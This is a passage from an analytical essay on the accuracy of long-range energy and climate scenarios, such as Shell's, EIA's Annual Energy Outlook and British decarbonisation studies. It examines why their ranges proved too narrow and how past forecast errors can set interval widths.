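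Andersson finds that Shell's scenario sets since 1967 have contrasted a harmonious market world with a chaotic one dominated by states. This contrast leaves little room for mixtures, such as China's rapid growth under heavy state direction, although one of the 1995 scenarios gave governments a constructive role.

The planners added security as a main theme in 2005, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The revision was sensible, but it came too late to help anyone who had planned with the 1998 scenarios.

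### Shell's claim about the 2008 recession

Shell's *Signals & Signposts* (2011) said that the company's two main recession scenarios, "Severe-yet-Sharp" and "Deeper-and-Longer", had so far "bracketed actual developments". Shell began using them in September 2008, when the bank Lehman Brothers failed and nine months after the American recession began. They therefore tested how well Shell could anticipate the course of a recession already under way, not whether it had foreseen the recession.

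The claim covers less than two and a half years, and Shell was judging scenarios it had used internally. The booklet's chart of the scenarios shows trend growth after the recession, which nobody could yet check in 2011. Shell also had a third, more extreme scenario, "Depression 2.0", which it considered unlikely. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence without the original figures.

Jefferson similarly writes that key developments have stayed within the ranges of Shell's 2008 and 2013 long-term scenarios, with new technology near the fast end and policy near the slow end, but he gives no figures. Even if he is right about both technology and policy, neither 2008 scenario combined fast technology with slow policy. "Blueprints" paired rapid technical change with effective climate policy, while "Scramble" had uncoordinated policy and a slower transition.

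### What British scenario writers left out

A wider range would have prevented any numerical miss, but a set of narrative scenarios can still fail if none of them includes a factor that turns out to matter. For example, widening the range of growth rates doesn't help a planner prepare for the privatization of their electricity supplier.

In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues looked for such omissions in twelve sets of British energy scenarios published between 1978 and 2002. They asked whether someone writing alternative histories of the period today would choose the same factors as the scenario writers did. Most of the sets came from models, but the scenario writers still had to decide which uncertainties to build them around.

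Those decisions followed the worries of the day. After the oil crises, authors varied economic growth, fuel prices and energy conservation. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, several added scenarios without nuclear power, and from the late 1990s most focused on climate policy. They largely missed four developments:

- the government privatized the gas and electricity industries and opened them to competition;
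- heavy industry closed or moved abroad;
- power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s;
- the economy went through recessions, including a deep one in 2008.

Gas is the most instructive case because the technology was well known. Experts in the 1980s agreed that gas was too valuable to burn in power stations, so almost nobody explored that use. The exception was a 1982 University of Birmingham model, which used gas when the modellers removed nuclear power from the options. Britain never abandoned nuclear power, but the scenario still revealed an option the others had missed.

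Privatization is harder to represent in a model because it has no obvious parameter. A narrative scenario could have included it more easily, but the first set of scenarios to vary how society was governed was in the Energy Review of 2002, after privatization was over. A narrative can include such a factor only if its writers think of it.

Despite these omissions, the scenarios' ranges sometimes contained the actual totals. Trutnevyte and colleagues compared energy demand with the seven sets that gave enough detail, and the combined range of these sets contained the actual trend. The government's sets of 1995 and 2000, which varied only growth and fuel prices, did not contain it. The combined range was wide partly because Friends of the Earth had published scenarios with sharply falling demand. Experts considered those scenarios extreme, but they were closer to the outcome than the government's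 1979 projections.

Hindsight makes this kind of study somewhat unfair. A reviewer can find a missing factor in any set of scenarios, and the study doesn't count the many factors that scenario writers rightly ignored. Its evidence is strongest for gas, because the scenario writers had the relevant facts and dismissed the option.

Later British scenarios repeated the pattern. Researchers at the Tyndall Centre, a climate research group, compared over 80 scenarios from 2000 to 2009 with what happened. Gharde, Mander and colleagues (2026), in *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, summarize the results:

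- Energy demand fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one scenario explored a fall to about that level.
- Many scenarios had coal plants capturing and storing their carbon dioxide on a large scale by 2022. Britain built none and has since stopped using coal for electricity.
- Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, faster than in most scenarios.

The outcome would fall among the lowest two of eighty independent scenarios by chance only about 2.5% of the time. These scenarios were not independent, but a common bias toward high demand is the most plausible explanation. The one accurate scenario came from the Tyndall Centre itself, which gives its researchers an interest in the finding. A group outside government had supplied the low estimate, as with Lovins's soft path and the Friends of the Earth scenarios.

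Gharde and colleagues also asked ten experts why the scenarios had gone wrong. Several said that government departments had commissioned much of the work and shaped the questions. The experts disagreed about carbon capture. One energy modeler said it had been reasonable to expect it to work, because oil companies had used the components for years. A climate policy researcher argued that promises of carbon capture had mainly served to delay regulation. The modeler nevertheless thought that scenario writers were now making the same mistake with technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and called current modeling results "totally fantastical".

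## Why scenario ranges come out too narrow

An outcome can fall outside a range because the range is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Kaack and colleagues' test of the Annual Energy Outlook helps to separate these two causes. They drew a normal distribution around each reference case, with the distance to the farthest side case as its standard deviation. This is a generous reading of the side cases, because it allows about a third of outcomes to fall beyond that distance. They compared it with distributions based on past errors or past fluctuations, most of which had the same center. For 15 of the 18 quantities, one of those with the same center was significantly more accurate. The location of the range can't explain that difference, so the side cases must have been the wrong width, and they were generally too narrow.

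### Changing one input at a time

Most of EIA's side cases change only one or a few assumptions, so the range for a quantity that depends on several inputs is too narrow even if each input varies by the right amount.

Suppose that five independent inputs affect energy use equally, and that each effect follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up, so the total has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. An agency publishes a high and a low case for each input, far enough apart to span 90% of that input's effect, which means 1.645 either side of the center. Every case leaves the other four inputs alone, so the whole set also reaches only 1.645 either side:

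1.645 / 2.24 ≈ 0.74

The range extends about 0.74 standard deviations of the total on either side of its midpoint and contains about 54% of outcomes. It would contain 76% with two equal inputs and 40% with ten.

If the inputs tend to rise and fall together, the total varies more and coverage drops further, to 38% when each pair of the five inputs has a correlation of 0.3. Oil prices and drilling technology are probably linked in this way, but EIA did not combine high prices with fast progress in its 2005 edition. The problem is much smaller when one input dominates. If one input accounts for 80% of the variance, a pair of cases for that input alone covers 86% of outcomes.

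California's power cuts of 2000 and 2001 followed a combination of changes that virtually nobody had expected. Craig and colleagues report that the state's own forecasts of peak demand were generally within 5% of the actual peak. But a dry winter in the Northwest reduced hydroelectric imports, neighboring states used more power, and many plants shut down, all at the same time. Utilities had to buy electricity on the spot market, while their customers paid fixed prices and had little reason to use less.

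Modelers can widen the range by moving several inputs together, but moving every input to its limit makes the range too wide. If the high case put all five inputs at the top of their 90% ranges and the low case put them all at the bottom, the range would contain 99.98% of outcomes. To cover 90%, each input needs to move by only 0.74 of its standard deviation.

EIA wrote in its 2017 edition that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections by developing side cases", so readers had some reason to treat the cases as a measure of uncertainty. But changing one input at a time can't by itself explain the average coverage of 14%, because coverage that low would require nearly ninety equal inputs in this example.

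### Keeping today's laws

EIA assumes unchanged laws in all its core side cases, including those for economic growth, oil prices, oil and gas supply, and the cost of zero-carbon power. A new law can therefore move the outcome away from all of these cases at once.

The wind and solar tax credits, which Congress kept extending after EIA assumed they would expire, show how such errors can repeat in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build 10 GW of wind power a year with the credit and 4 GW without it, and that the credit has two years left. A ten-year projection that assumes the credit will expire on schedule gives 2 × 10 + 8 × 4 = 52 GW. If Congress keeps extending the credit, developers build 100 GW. Side cases that raise or lower the projection by 20% span only 42 to 62 GW. If EIA again assumes in the next edition that the credit will expire, that projection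 is also too low, so averaging the editions doesn't cancel the error.

Other policy changes had similar effects. State renewable energy standards increased the growth of wind and solar power, and the late-2015 repeal of restrictions on crude oil exports let exports rise faster than EIA had projected.

This cause is certain because EIA states the rule openly, but the size of its effect is harder to establish. Wind and solar equipment also became cheaper and more productive, and EIA doesn't divide the error between policy and technology. Rerunning an old edition with the laws Congress later passed would show how much policy contributed.

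### Overconfidence

Modelers also choose the high and low values for each input, and people tend to set such limits too close together. Psychologists test this by asking people for a low value that they think has a 1% chance of being above the truth and a high value that they think has a 1% chance of being below it. Only 2% of true values should fall outside these limits. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the experiments and found that 20% to 50% did.

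Alpert and Raiffa carried out the best-known of these experiments at Harvard in the 1960s and describe it in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (online edition 2013). Participants estimated ten quantities. Even on the two questions about their own group, 17% of the true values fell outside the limits they stated. Pickhardt and Wallace repeated the test with several other groups and found 38% to 48% outside. After participants saw their results and tried again, the figure was still at least 30%.

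An experiment by Brown is closer to energy forecasting, because participants received extensive past data for each of 14 quantities. For the consumer price index, for example, they saw every quarter since 1962. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside the participants' limits. If they had used the lowest and highest past values as their limits, they would have had no misses for 11 of the 14 quantities.

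People also widen their ranges too little as the horizon grows. Pickhardt and Wallace had students run a simulated factory and predict events in it. For events one day ahead, 7% of outcomes fell outside the students' limits, compared with 24% at two days and 32% at three.

One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their best estimate and adjust it too little in each direction. Modelers may do the same when they choose high and low inputs by adjusting a reference case. If so, the wording of the question could matter. In an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, the true value fell outside participants' ranges less often when they were given values and judged the probabilities than when they had to name the values themselves. Asking how likely oil is to exceed $150 a barrel may therefore work better than asking how high the price could go.

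Overconfidence isn't universal. Weather forecasters did very well when Murphy and Winkler asked them for ranges for the next day's high temperature. They had given probabilities daily for years and had soon learned whether they were right, whereas people who write a 25-year outlook may have retired before the target year. But when another group of weather forecasters made predictions up to five days ahead, half of the outcomes fell outside a range that should have contained 72%. Training can help, at least on simple questions. With one method that Schaefer and Borcherding tested, misses fell from 50% to 6% over four sessions with feedback.

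These experiments are strong evidence about people in general but only indirect evidence about scenario writers. Most participants were students answering short questions. EIA's analysts work with data and models. They often set their cases by a simple rule, such as raising and lowering an input by 50%, without saying how likely the outcome is to fall between the high and low cases.

Using narrow input ranges, changing one input at a time and misplacing the center can together reduce coverage a lot, even if each error is moderate. The table extends the example with five inputs.

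| Share of each input's effect that its two cases span | Coverage if the center is right | Coverage if the center is off by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 35% |
| 68% | 35% | 22% |
| 50% | 24% | 15% |

A central error of this size is realistic. In EIA's 2018 review, projections of total energy use were too high in 82% of comparisons. If errors were normally distributed, a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations would produce that figure. The lowest coverage in the table is close to the actual 14%, although other combinations of errors could give the same result.

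### Detailed storylines

Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines make overconfidence worse. The more detail a story has, the more probable most people find it, and the more trouble they have thinking of other ways to reach the same outcome. Lawyers, for example, give a trial outcome a higher probability when someone describes it in more detail.

Adding details to a story makes it less probable. If a story about low emissions requires four developments, and each has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 24% chance. Low emissions could also happen in other ways, so they are more probable than any one story about them. A planner who judges how likely low emissions are from a single story may overlook those other ways.

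Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues see storylines about physical climate change as protection against false precision and surprise, because researchers can use them to explore the limits of what is plausible. Craig and colleagues describe a set of seven American scenarios whose writers did this deliberately, by including one they considered implausible, in which a preacher from the West persuades the country to live with less.

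Shell's record partly supports each side. Before the 1973 embargo, its planners imagined oil producers restricting supply, but in 1995 they dropped their scenario of a divided world because globalization seemed inevitable. Storylines can't be the main reason for EIA's narrow ranges, since its side cases change model inputs and have little or no story. Morgan and Keith relied on general research about human judgment. A more direct test would have one group write detailed scenarios and another list possible outcomes, then compare their ranges with what happened.

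### Models that share assumptions

Agreement between models is good evidence only if their errors are largely independent. Suppose each of ten models is equally likely to be too high or too low. The outcome falls outside their range only when all ten err in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 2/1,024, or 0.2%. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of models, the probability is 18%, and at a correlation of 0.8 it is 46%.

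Shared inputs are well documented. EIA takes the economic inputs for all eleven cases of its 2026 edition from one company's three scenarios, and many utilities in the western United States bought their economic forecasts from the same company.

A large model may also add little to its input assumptions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, spent several years and millions of dollars on a study of future energy supply. Craig and colleagues report that Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced the study's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the main input assumptions. Another team using the same assumptions in a different model might well have reached the same results, but that agreement would have been poor evidence that the assumptions were right.

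It is less clear how strongly errors are correlated between separate modeling groups, or how much it matters that the same experts review their work. Errors from different methods are at least partly independent. Huss compared forecasting techniques for electric utilities and found that combinations seemed to do better than any single time-series technique he tested. Combining them would not have helped if they all made the same errors.

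### Reasons to avoid extreme cases

Institutions can also influence which futures their analysts consider. Craig and colleagues write that forecasts often reflect the sponsoring institution's views too strongly and that forecasters play down or ignore other perspectives. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected sustained growth in electricity demand in order to make the case for nuclear power plants. President Nixon's 1973 plan to end oil imports by 1980 came with a graph that had little or no analysis behind it, and imports in 1980 were higher than in 1973.

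These examples are good evidence that sponsors push forecasts in a direction they like. They are weaker evidence that sponsors make ranges narrower, because a sponsor who wants a high forecast may raise the whole range without changing its width.

The survey in which energy specialists graded Lovins's work provides some evidence about why scenario ranges are too narrow. It found that studies with a reputation for high quality tended to be uncontroversial and to reflect accepted ideas. Analysts who want their colleagues' approval therefore have a reason to leave out extreme cases. But controversial work could have more influence. Specialists on both sides of the energy debate gave Lovins an A or A− for influence. They gave a study by the Ford Foundation and Resources for the Future an A for quality but only a D and a C for influence.

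The survey measured how people received finished studies, so it can't show which cases the authors had considered and dropped. Early drafts and records of internal reviews would be better evidence. Without them, the claim that institutions narrow their ranges to avoid criticism is plausible but poorly documented.

### Ranges that became wider

EIA's ranges vary a lot in width between editions, whereas caution and overconfidence alone would probably make them narrow in every edition. The width varies partly because the number of cases does. The average gap between the lowest and highest of three random draws from a normal distribution is 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for 25 draws.

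The 2016 edition had unusually many cases. Kaack and colleagues note that some of its ranges may be as wide as the intervals they built from past data, which they designed to contain 96% of outcomes.

Starting with the 2006 edition, EIA also set its low and high oil price cases much further apart. Actual prices were rising quickly at the time, so EIA was probably reacting to a recent surprise. The change did not solve the coverage problem. Eight of the eleven editions behind the 14% average date from 2006 or later, and coverage was still low for every quantity, including oil prices.

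Widening a range doesn't help much when modelers hold the wrong assumption fixed. The IEA kept annual solar additions roughly constant in its scenarios, and EIA varied the number of wells in its 2010 shale cases but not how much gas each well produced. Even at twice their original width, the IEA's 2010 range for solar power in 2020 and EIA's 2010 shale range for gas production would have been far too low.

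## Whether a missed outcome counts against a scenario set that does not predict

The publishers of these scenarios can respond to every miss by saying that they never predicted anything. That defense is partly valid, but they also make claims about their scenarios that outcomes can contradict.

Shell says that its scenarios are neither forecasts nor projections and that investors should not rely on them. It designs them to make managers think about events that may be only remotely possible. But in the same notice, Shell writes that for Archipelagos, a recent scenario, it uses plausible assumptions "to determine what we believe will occur in the future". This wording describes a forecast, though it may just be careless drafting.

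EIA writes in its 2026 outlook that its cases show what could happen, not what will. It adds that the cases "represent a range of outcomes", that governments and companies use the projections, and that certain ranges of outcomes "appear robust under multiple scenarios". A planner could fairly read the last statement as advice about what to expect.

Pedersen and colleagues say that emissions scenarios are not predictions, because the future is fundamentally uncertain. But they also want scenarios to be plausible, and they check whether existing scenarios still are by comparing them with actual trends. They therefore accept that an outcome can count against a scenario.

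### Reasons to excuse a miss

A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held. The growth of wind power after Congress extended the tax credits, for example, can't show that EIA was wrong about what would have happened without the extension.

James Hodges and James Dewar, of the research institute RAND, gave a more general reason in 1992. As Craig and colleagues summarize their argument, a model can earn high confidence only if the situation it describes meets four conditions:

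- people can observe it;
- its structure stays constant over time;
- its structure also stays constant when conditions outside the model change;
- people can collect ample and accurate data about it.

Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, which is why satellite navigation works. Long-range energy use fails the two conditions about structure, as the changed relation between energy and GDP after 1973 showed, so nobody can validate a model of it, however carefully the modelers work. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, had already argued that most combat models will never be properly validated, but he identified six legitimate uses for them.

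Craig and colleagues list seven uses for long-range energy forecasts, including checking that energy data add up and training utility executives, but accurate prediction is not among them. They consider a forecast successful if it helps energy planners, influences how the public or policymakers see the subject, captures current understanding of the physical and economic principles, or highlights an important trend.

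A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. If analysts warn of a shortage and the government responds by saving energy, the shortage may never come. Craig and colleagues report that, according to later interviews, some American energy studies of the 1970s influenced policy. One was a 1974 Ford Foundation study that called for regulation to save energy. Many people resented it at first, but its conclusions became orthodox within four years. Such warnings may have helped keep energy use in 2000 below the forecasts.

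### Why the excuses are too broad

It is legitimate to publish a range that assumes unchanged laws, but the publisher should describe it as the range under current laws. A utility deciding whether to build a power station also needs to know what could happen if the laws change.

Hodges and Dewar's conditions explain why a good record doesn't justify much trust, since the structure may change next year. But a bad record is still informative, because an outcome far outside the range shows that the publisher left out a change large enough to matter. A modeler who knows the structure may change also has a reason to publish a wider range.

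Craig and colleagues' criteria are too easy to meet, because a forecast needs to satisfy only one of them and influence counts even when it does harm. The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 projection helped persuade utilities to order nuclear plants. It would count as a success because it influenced policy, although demand grew much more slowly than projected and the plants did not become cheaper as promised. One of Craig and colleagues' seven uses, finding the limits of what can happen, also depends on accuracy. Their example is a physicists' study from the mid-1970s that used the laws of thermodynamics to calculate the minimum energy various tasks require. If a task were done with less energy than that, the calculation would be wrong.

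A missed forecast can be excused as self-defeating only if there is evidence that people acted on it and that their actions were large enough to explain the error. The IEA's low solar projections can't be excused this way, since they are unlikely to have caused the solar boom. People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it, so anyone who excuses misses on these grounds should also question some accurate forecasts. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and concluded that electricity demand would grow more slowly. California then wrote the results of this kind of analysis into efficiency law, which reduced demand further.

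Unlike a single forecast, a scenario set can include a case in which people heed the warning. The 1990 climate scenarios had two such cases, but the next two families of scenarios had none.

### What a publisher claims by giving a range

Users often treat scenario ranges as limits. Pedersen and colleagues note that negotiators in United Nations climate talks often use the emissions ranges. In 2012, Germany's electricity regulator based grid planning on four scenarios, two of them extreme, that were supposed to cover the whole span of probable developments. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, criticizes this practice because a grid that works in all four scenarios may fail in some other future. The future can vary in many ways at once, so a few extreme cases can't represent every possibility.

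Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates two statements that a publisher might make:

- these outcomes are possible;
- these are all the possible outcomes.

An outcome outside the range contradicts only the claim that the scenarios cover every possibility. If EIA says only that gas production of 17 to 26 trillion cubic feet is possible, production of 37 trillion doesn't prove it wrong. A reader who concludes from that range that 37 trillion is impossible commits what Betz calls the verificationist fallacy, which means treating anything not shown to be possible as impossible.

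His example is the IPCC's 2001 range for sea-level rise. The IPCC based it entirely on climate models, although researchers knew the models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore contained only outcomes that scientists had established, and omitted higher ones they had no grounds to rule out. The IPCC has since added upper limits that don't depend only on the models.

Betz proposed a different procedure in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009). A publisher would start with every future that anyone can describe and remove those that contradict current knowledge, instead of including only the futures that models can produce. An outcome outside this range would reveal a serious error, because the publisher would have claimed a reason for excluding it. But the range would be much wider, and may be too wide to help anyone choose between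 plans.

Betz's view, if applied strictly, also weakens the claims that publishers do make. Energy and climate models contain assumptions that modelers know to be false, so he argues that a model result alone doesn't establish that a future is possible. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, replies that all scientific models simplify, yet we can still learn about the real world from many of them. If model results showed only what is possible, scientists would have to ignore the evidence those results provide about the outer limits of warming and about which outcomes are more likely. Dethier's argument is persuasive for climate models, which have a good record, but weaker for energy models, whose record is much worse.

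A publisher can also make a testable statement without giving exact probabilities. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has tossed a coin a hundred times with a pundit who knows nothing about two sports teams. Both may give odds of 50:50, but only the statistician has evidence for them. Possibility theory lets forecasters record this difference. It treats the possibility of an event as an upper limit on its uncertain probability. Suppose a publisher says that each of ten independent outcomes has at most a 10% chance of falling outside its range. If five do, the statement is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of five or more would be below 0.2% if it were true.

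### The 2001 dispute over probabilities

In 2001 the IPCC projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The range rested partly on the SRES emissions scenarios, whose developers had declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that May in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), arguing that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it.

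Schneider thought that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. According to the IPCC (2007), John Reilly and colleagues shared this concern and estimated a 90% range for warming of 1.1°C to 4.5°C. Another team used different methods and found a range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C. It treated 35 SRES scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider had expected users to do.

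Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the SRES authors, answered in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), which called on researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. The IPCC's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass review. They especially doubted that anyone could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends after 2050.

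Betz's later work supports Grübler and Nakicenovic on method. Scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so counting them doesn't produce probabilities. Asking experts for probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, unless they have relevant experience. In one survey about the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, the probabilities experts gave broke the basic rules of probability.

But Schneider was right about users. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion, depending on the scenario. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion. Betz reports that the economy minister took this to mean the reserves were sufficient, but they covered only the costs near the low end of the range.

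The SRES authors refused to give probabilities, so no one can test whether their scenarios were well calibrated. The scenarios can still be compared with outcomes in other ways, and the authors later relied on such a comparison themselves. When Castles and Henderson criticized the SRES growth rates, Nakicenovic, Grübler and colleagues responded with *IPCC SRES Revisited*, which set out to "validate" the scenarios against recent trends in economic growth and emissions. If agreement with recent trends supports a scenario set, disagreement has to count against it.

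Researchers still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) attempts to do so, which the SRES team refused to do. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) instead questioned whether planners need to predict before they act. If experts disagree about how the system works, planners can look for policies that do acceptably well in many futures.

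### Three less demanding tests

An evaluator can take the disclaimers seriously and still judge a set. Three tests ask for less than accurate prediction:

- **True inputs:** would the model have been right if its authors had known the actual prices, growth and policies?
- **Foreseeability:** could the authors have foreseen the missed outcome, and did it matter to the decisions that users faced?
- **Plans:** did the plans that people based on the scenarios turn out well?

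Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 forecast of American energy use is a useful example because Craig and colleagues give both its assumed prices and its result. It was a single forecast, but an evaluator can treat each scenario in a set the same way.

The forecast fails the true-inputs test. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones in 2000, yet their figure for energy use was 63% too high. A wrong assumption about GDP growth can't plausibly explain an error that large. If energy use rose in proportion to GDP, they would have had to assume GDP growth of about 5.6% a year from 1979 to 2000 to produce that error, when the actual rate was about 3.2%.

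It also fails on foreseeability. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* defines an outcome as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how the world works. This definition reduces the risk of judging with hindsight. Low energy use was possible in this sense in 1979. Lovins had described it, physicists had shown how much energy better engineering could save, and California's analysts already expected electricity demand to grow more slowly. The difference also mattered to any utility deciding whether to build a power station.

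The plans test gives mixed results. A utility that built power stations to meet the forecast demand would have built too many. A homeowner using the same forecast to decide whether to insulate a house needed only the prices, which were about right.

The three tests disagree more clearly when applied to two other forecasts for 2000.

| Forecast | True inputs | Foreseeability | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
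| Dupree and West's total, 1972 | Fails | Partly excused | Power stations fail |
| Lovins's renewables, 1976 | No verdict | Fails | Relying on renewables fails |
| Hudson and Jorgenson's total, 1979 | Fails | Fails | Power stations fail, insulation succeeds |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep rising in step with GDP. American GDP grew about 2.65-fold between 1970 and 2000, but even with that actual growth, their method gives roughly 191 EJ, which is 85% too high. Their failure to foresee the oil embargo is easier to excuse. Shell's planners had imagined oil producers restricting supply, but as Craig and colleagues point out, nobody could have known that an embargo would happen or when. This is a better excuse for a single forecast than for a range, which could have included a supply crisis without giving its date.

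Lovins's scenario depended on strong government support, which never came, so the outcome doesn't show whether he was right about the technology. But critics doubted his figure for renewables at the time, and anyone who relied on that much renewable energy would have run short. A publisher who wants to avoid blame would prefer the true-inputs test here, while a planner would care more about the other two.

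The true-inputs test is the best way to judge a model. Dethier cites research by Hausfather and colleagues showing that climate models since the 1970s have predicted the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature well. Scientists can keep such a model even if its emissions inputs were wrong. But the test requires a model with inputs to correct. Chauncey Starr projected that 50% of primary energy would be used to generate electricity in 2000 by extending the past growth in that share. The actual share was 33%, but his calculation had no economic inputs to correct. Correcting one input can also make a projection worse if its errors had offset each other, as in EIA's early energy totals.

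The plans test is closest to what users want, but its result depends as much on the plan as on the scenarios. Craig and colleagues mention computer companies that build each machine only after a customer orders it. Such a company can survive a very bad sales forecast. Planners may also ignore the scenarios, as Shell's managers sometimes did, in which case the test cannot be applied.

For a set that people use as a range, foreseeability is the fairest of the three tests because it excuses real surprises but not the omission of futures that others had already described. Its weakness is that evaluators must agree on what people could have known. Publishers could make this easier by stating which values they have ruled out for each main quantity, and why. In 2010, for example, the IEA could have stated whether it had ruled out 700 GW of solar panels by 2020. Ruling that out would have been a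 clear mistake, but if the IEA had said that it had not done so, readers would have known not to treat its highest figure of 138 GW as a limit.

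## Setting the width of a range from past errors

A publisher that won't say which values it has ruled out can still report how far its earlier projections were from the actual outcomes. Statisticians use these errors to build an empirical prediction interval, a range based on the assumption that the next projection will miss by about as much as past ones did. Williams and Goodman published the method in 1971, but it took so much repeated calculation that Gardner (1988) knew of no reported application since. Computers have made the calculation easy, and the US National Hurricane Center now uses past errors to draw the cone around a storm's forecast track.

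### Building the interval

1. Collect every past projection whose target year has passed, and calculate its error: ε = projection / actual − 1. A projection 10% too high has an error of 0.10.
2. Group the errors by horizon, so that ten-year errors are compared only with other ten-year errors.
3. Summarize each group, either by its standard deviation or by listing the errors in order.
4. Turn the formula around and apply it to the new projection: actual = projection / (1 + ε).

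Kaack and colleagues list the standard deviations of projection errors for eighteen quantities in the Annual Energy Outlook. The standard deviation for electricity sales ten years ahead is 8.0%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center, so the 80% interval runs from an error of −10.3% to one of +10.3%. For a projection of 4,000 TWh, this gives a range of about 3,630 to 4,460 TWh.

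Prices need a different formula because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. Kaack and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of projection / actual. For inflation-adjusted oil prices projected ten years ahead, the standard deviation of this logarithm is 0.865, so a projection of $80 a barrel has an 80% interval of $26 to $242. Few planners would find so wide a range helpful, but it reflects the size of EIA's past errors in projecting oil prices.

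### Four ways to describe the errors

Kaack and colleagues compared four versions of the method, estimating each from the record up to 2002 and testing it on the 2003 to 2014 editions.

| Source of the width | Shape | Center | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors | As observed | Shifted by the median past error | 2 |
| Past errors | As observed | Reference case | 4 |
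| Past errors | Normal | Reference case | 9 |
| Past changes in the quantity itself | Normal | Reference case | 3 |

The version in the first row is Williams and Goodman's original. The version in the last row doesn't need a record of past forecasts. For a ten-year horizon, it calculates the change between every pair of historical values ten years apart and uses the standard deviation of those changes.

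To rank the versions, Kaack and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome. Lower scores are better. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and y is the outcome, the score is

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upward. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

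CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term gives credit for spread, but a forecast that is too wide loses more on the first term than it gains on the second. When the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute error.

The invented forecasts below show the trade-off. Each gives equal probability to the values listed.

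| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 100 | Score if the outcome is 115 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 15 |
| 95, 100, 105 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| 80, 100, 120 | 4.4 | 9.4 |

Kaack and colleagues scored EIA's reference, highest and lowest cases as three equally likely values. A normal distribution fitted to past errors scored significantly better than these cases for all eighteen quantities, while Williams and Goodman's original method did so for only six.

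The ranking among the four versions is less certain than the advantage over the cases. For thirteen quantities, the best version beat the second best by less than 5%. Leaving out the data for 2015 changed which version did best for three natural gas quantities. The significance tests also treated scores from successive editions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

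Kaack and colleagues also tested whether the intervals were calibrated, but left those results out of the paper because the test was a poor way to rank methods. The published results therefore show that error-based intervals performed better than EIA's cases, but not whether an 80% interval contained 80% of outcomes.

Past errors were a better guide to the width of the range than to its center. Correcting the reference case for past bias usually made it less accurate, because most biases did not last. Simple alternatives were often more accurate than the reference case. Assuming no change did better for ten quantities, and extending a straight line through the last seven years of data did significantly better for eight. However, Kaack and colleagues chose seven years because that length worked best in the test period, which a forecaster in 2003 could not have known.

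### How much wider the cases would need to be

A rough calculation from the 14% coverage of EIA's cases shows how much wider the range would have to be to contain most outcomes. Suppose that errors are normal and centered on the reference case, and that the range extends k standard deviations on either side. Its coverage is then 2Φ(k) − 1, where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below k. Coverage of 14% implies a k of about 0.18, while 80% requires 1.28 and 90% requires 1.64. The range would therefore have to be about seven times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes and about nine times as wide to contain 90%.

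These factors are only an illustration, because the 14% is an average over eighteen quantities and eight horizons, and a single factor could leave some ranges far too narrow and make others too wide. Suppose coverage were 2% for half of the quantities and 26% for the other half. The average would still be 14%, but to reach 80% coverage, the ranges in the first half would need to be 51 times as wide and those in the second only about four times. If EIA made every range seven times as wide, coverage would rise to about 14% in the first half and 98% in the second, or 56% on average.

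The average is also uncertain, since it rests on few independent outcomes. If true coverage were 25%, the factor needed for 80% coverage would fall to four, and if it were 8%, the factor would rise to thirteen. An off-center reference case makes less difference. If it is typically wrong by one standard deviation in the same direction, the factor falls only from about seven to about six.

A planner can avoid the factor by using the standard deviations for each quantity and horizon directly. EIA's retrospectives have included a table of these standard deviations since at least 2018, calculated with Kaack and colleagues' method for horizons up to fifteen years.

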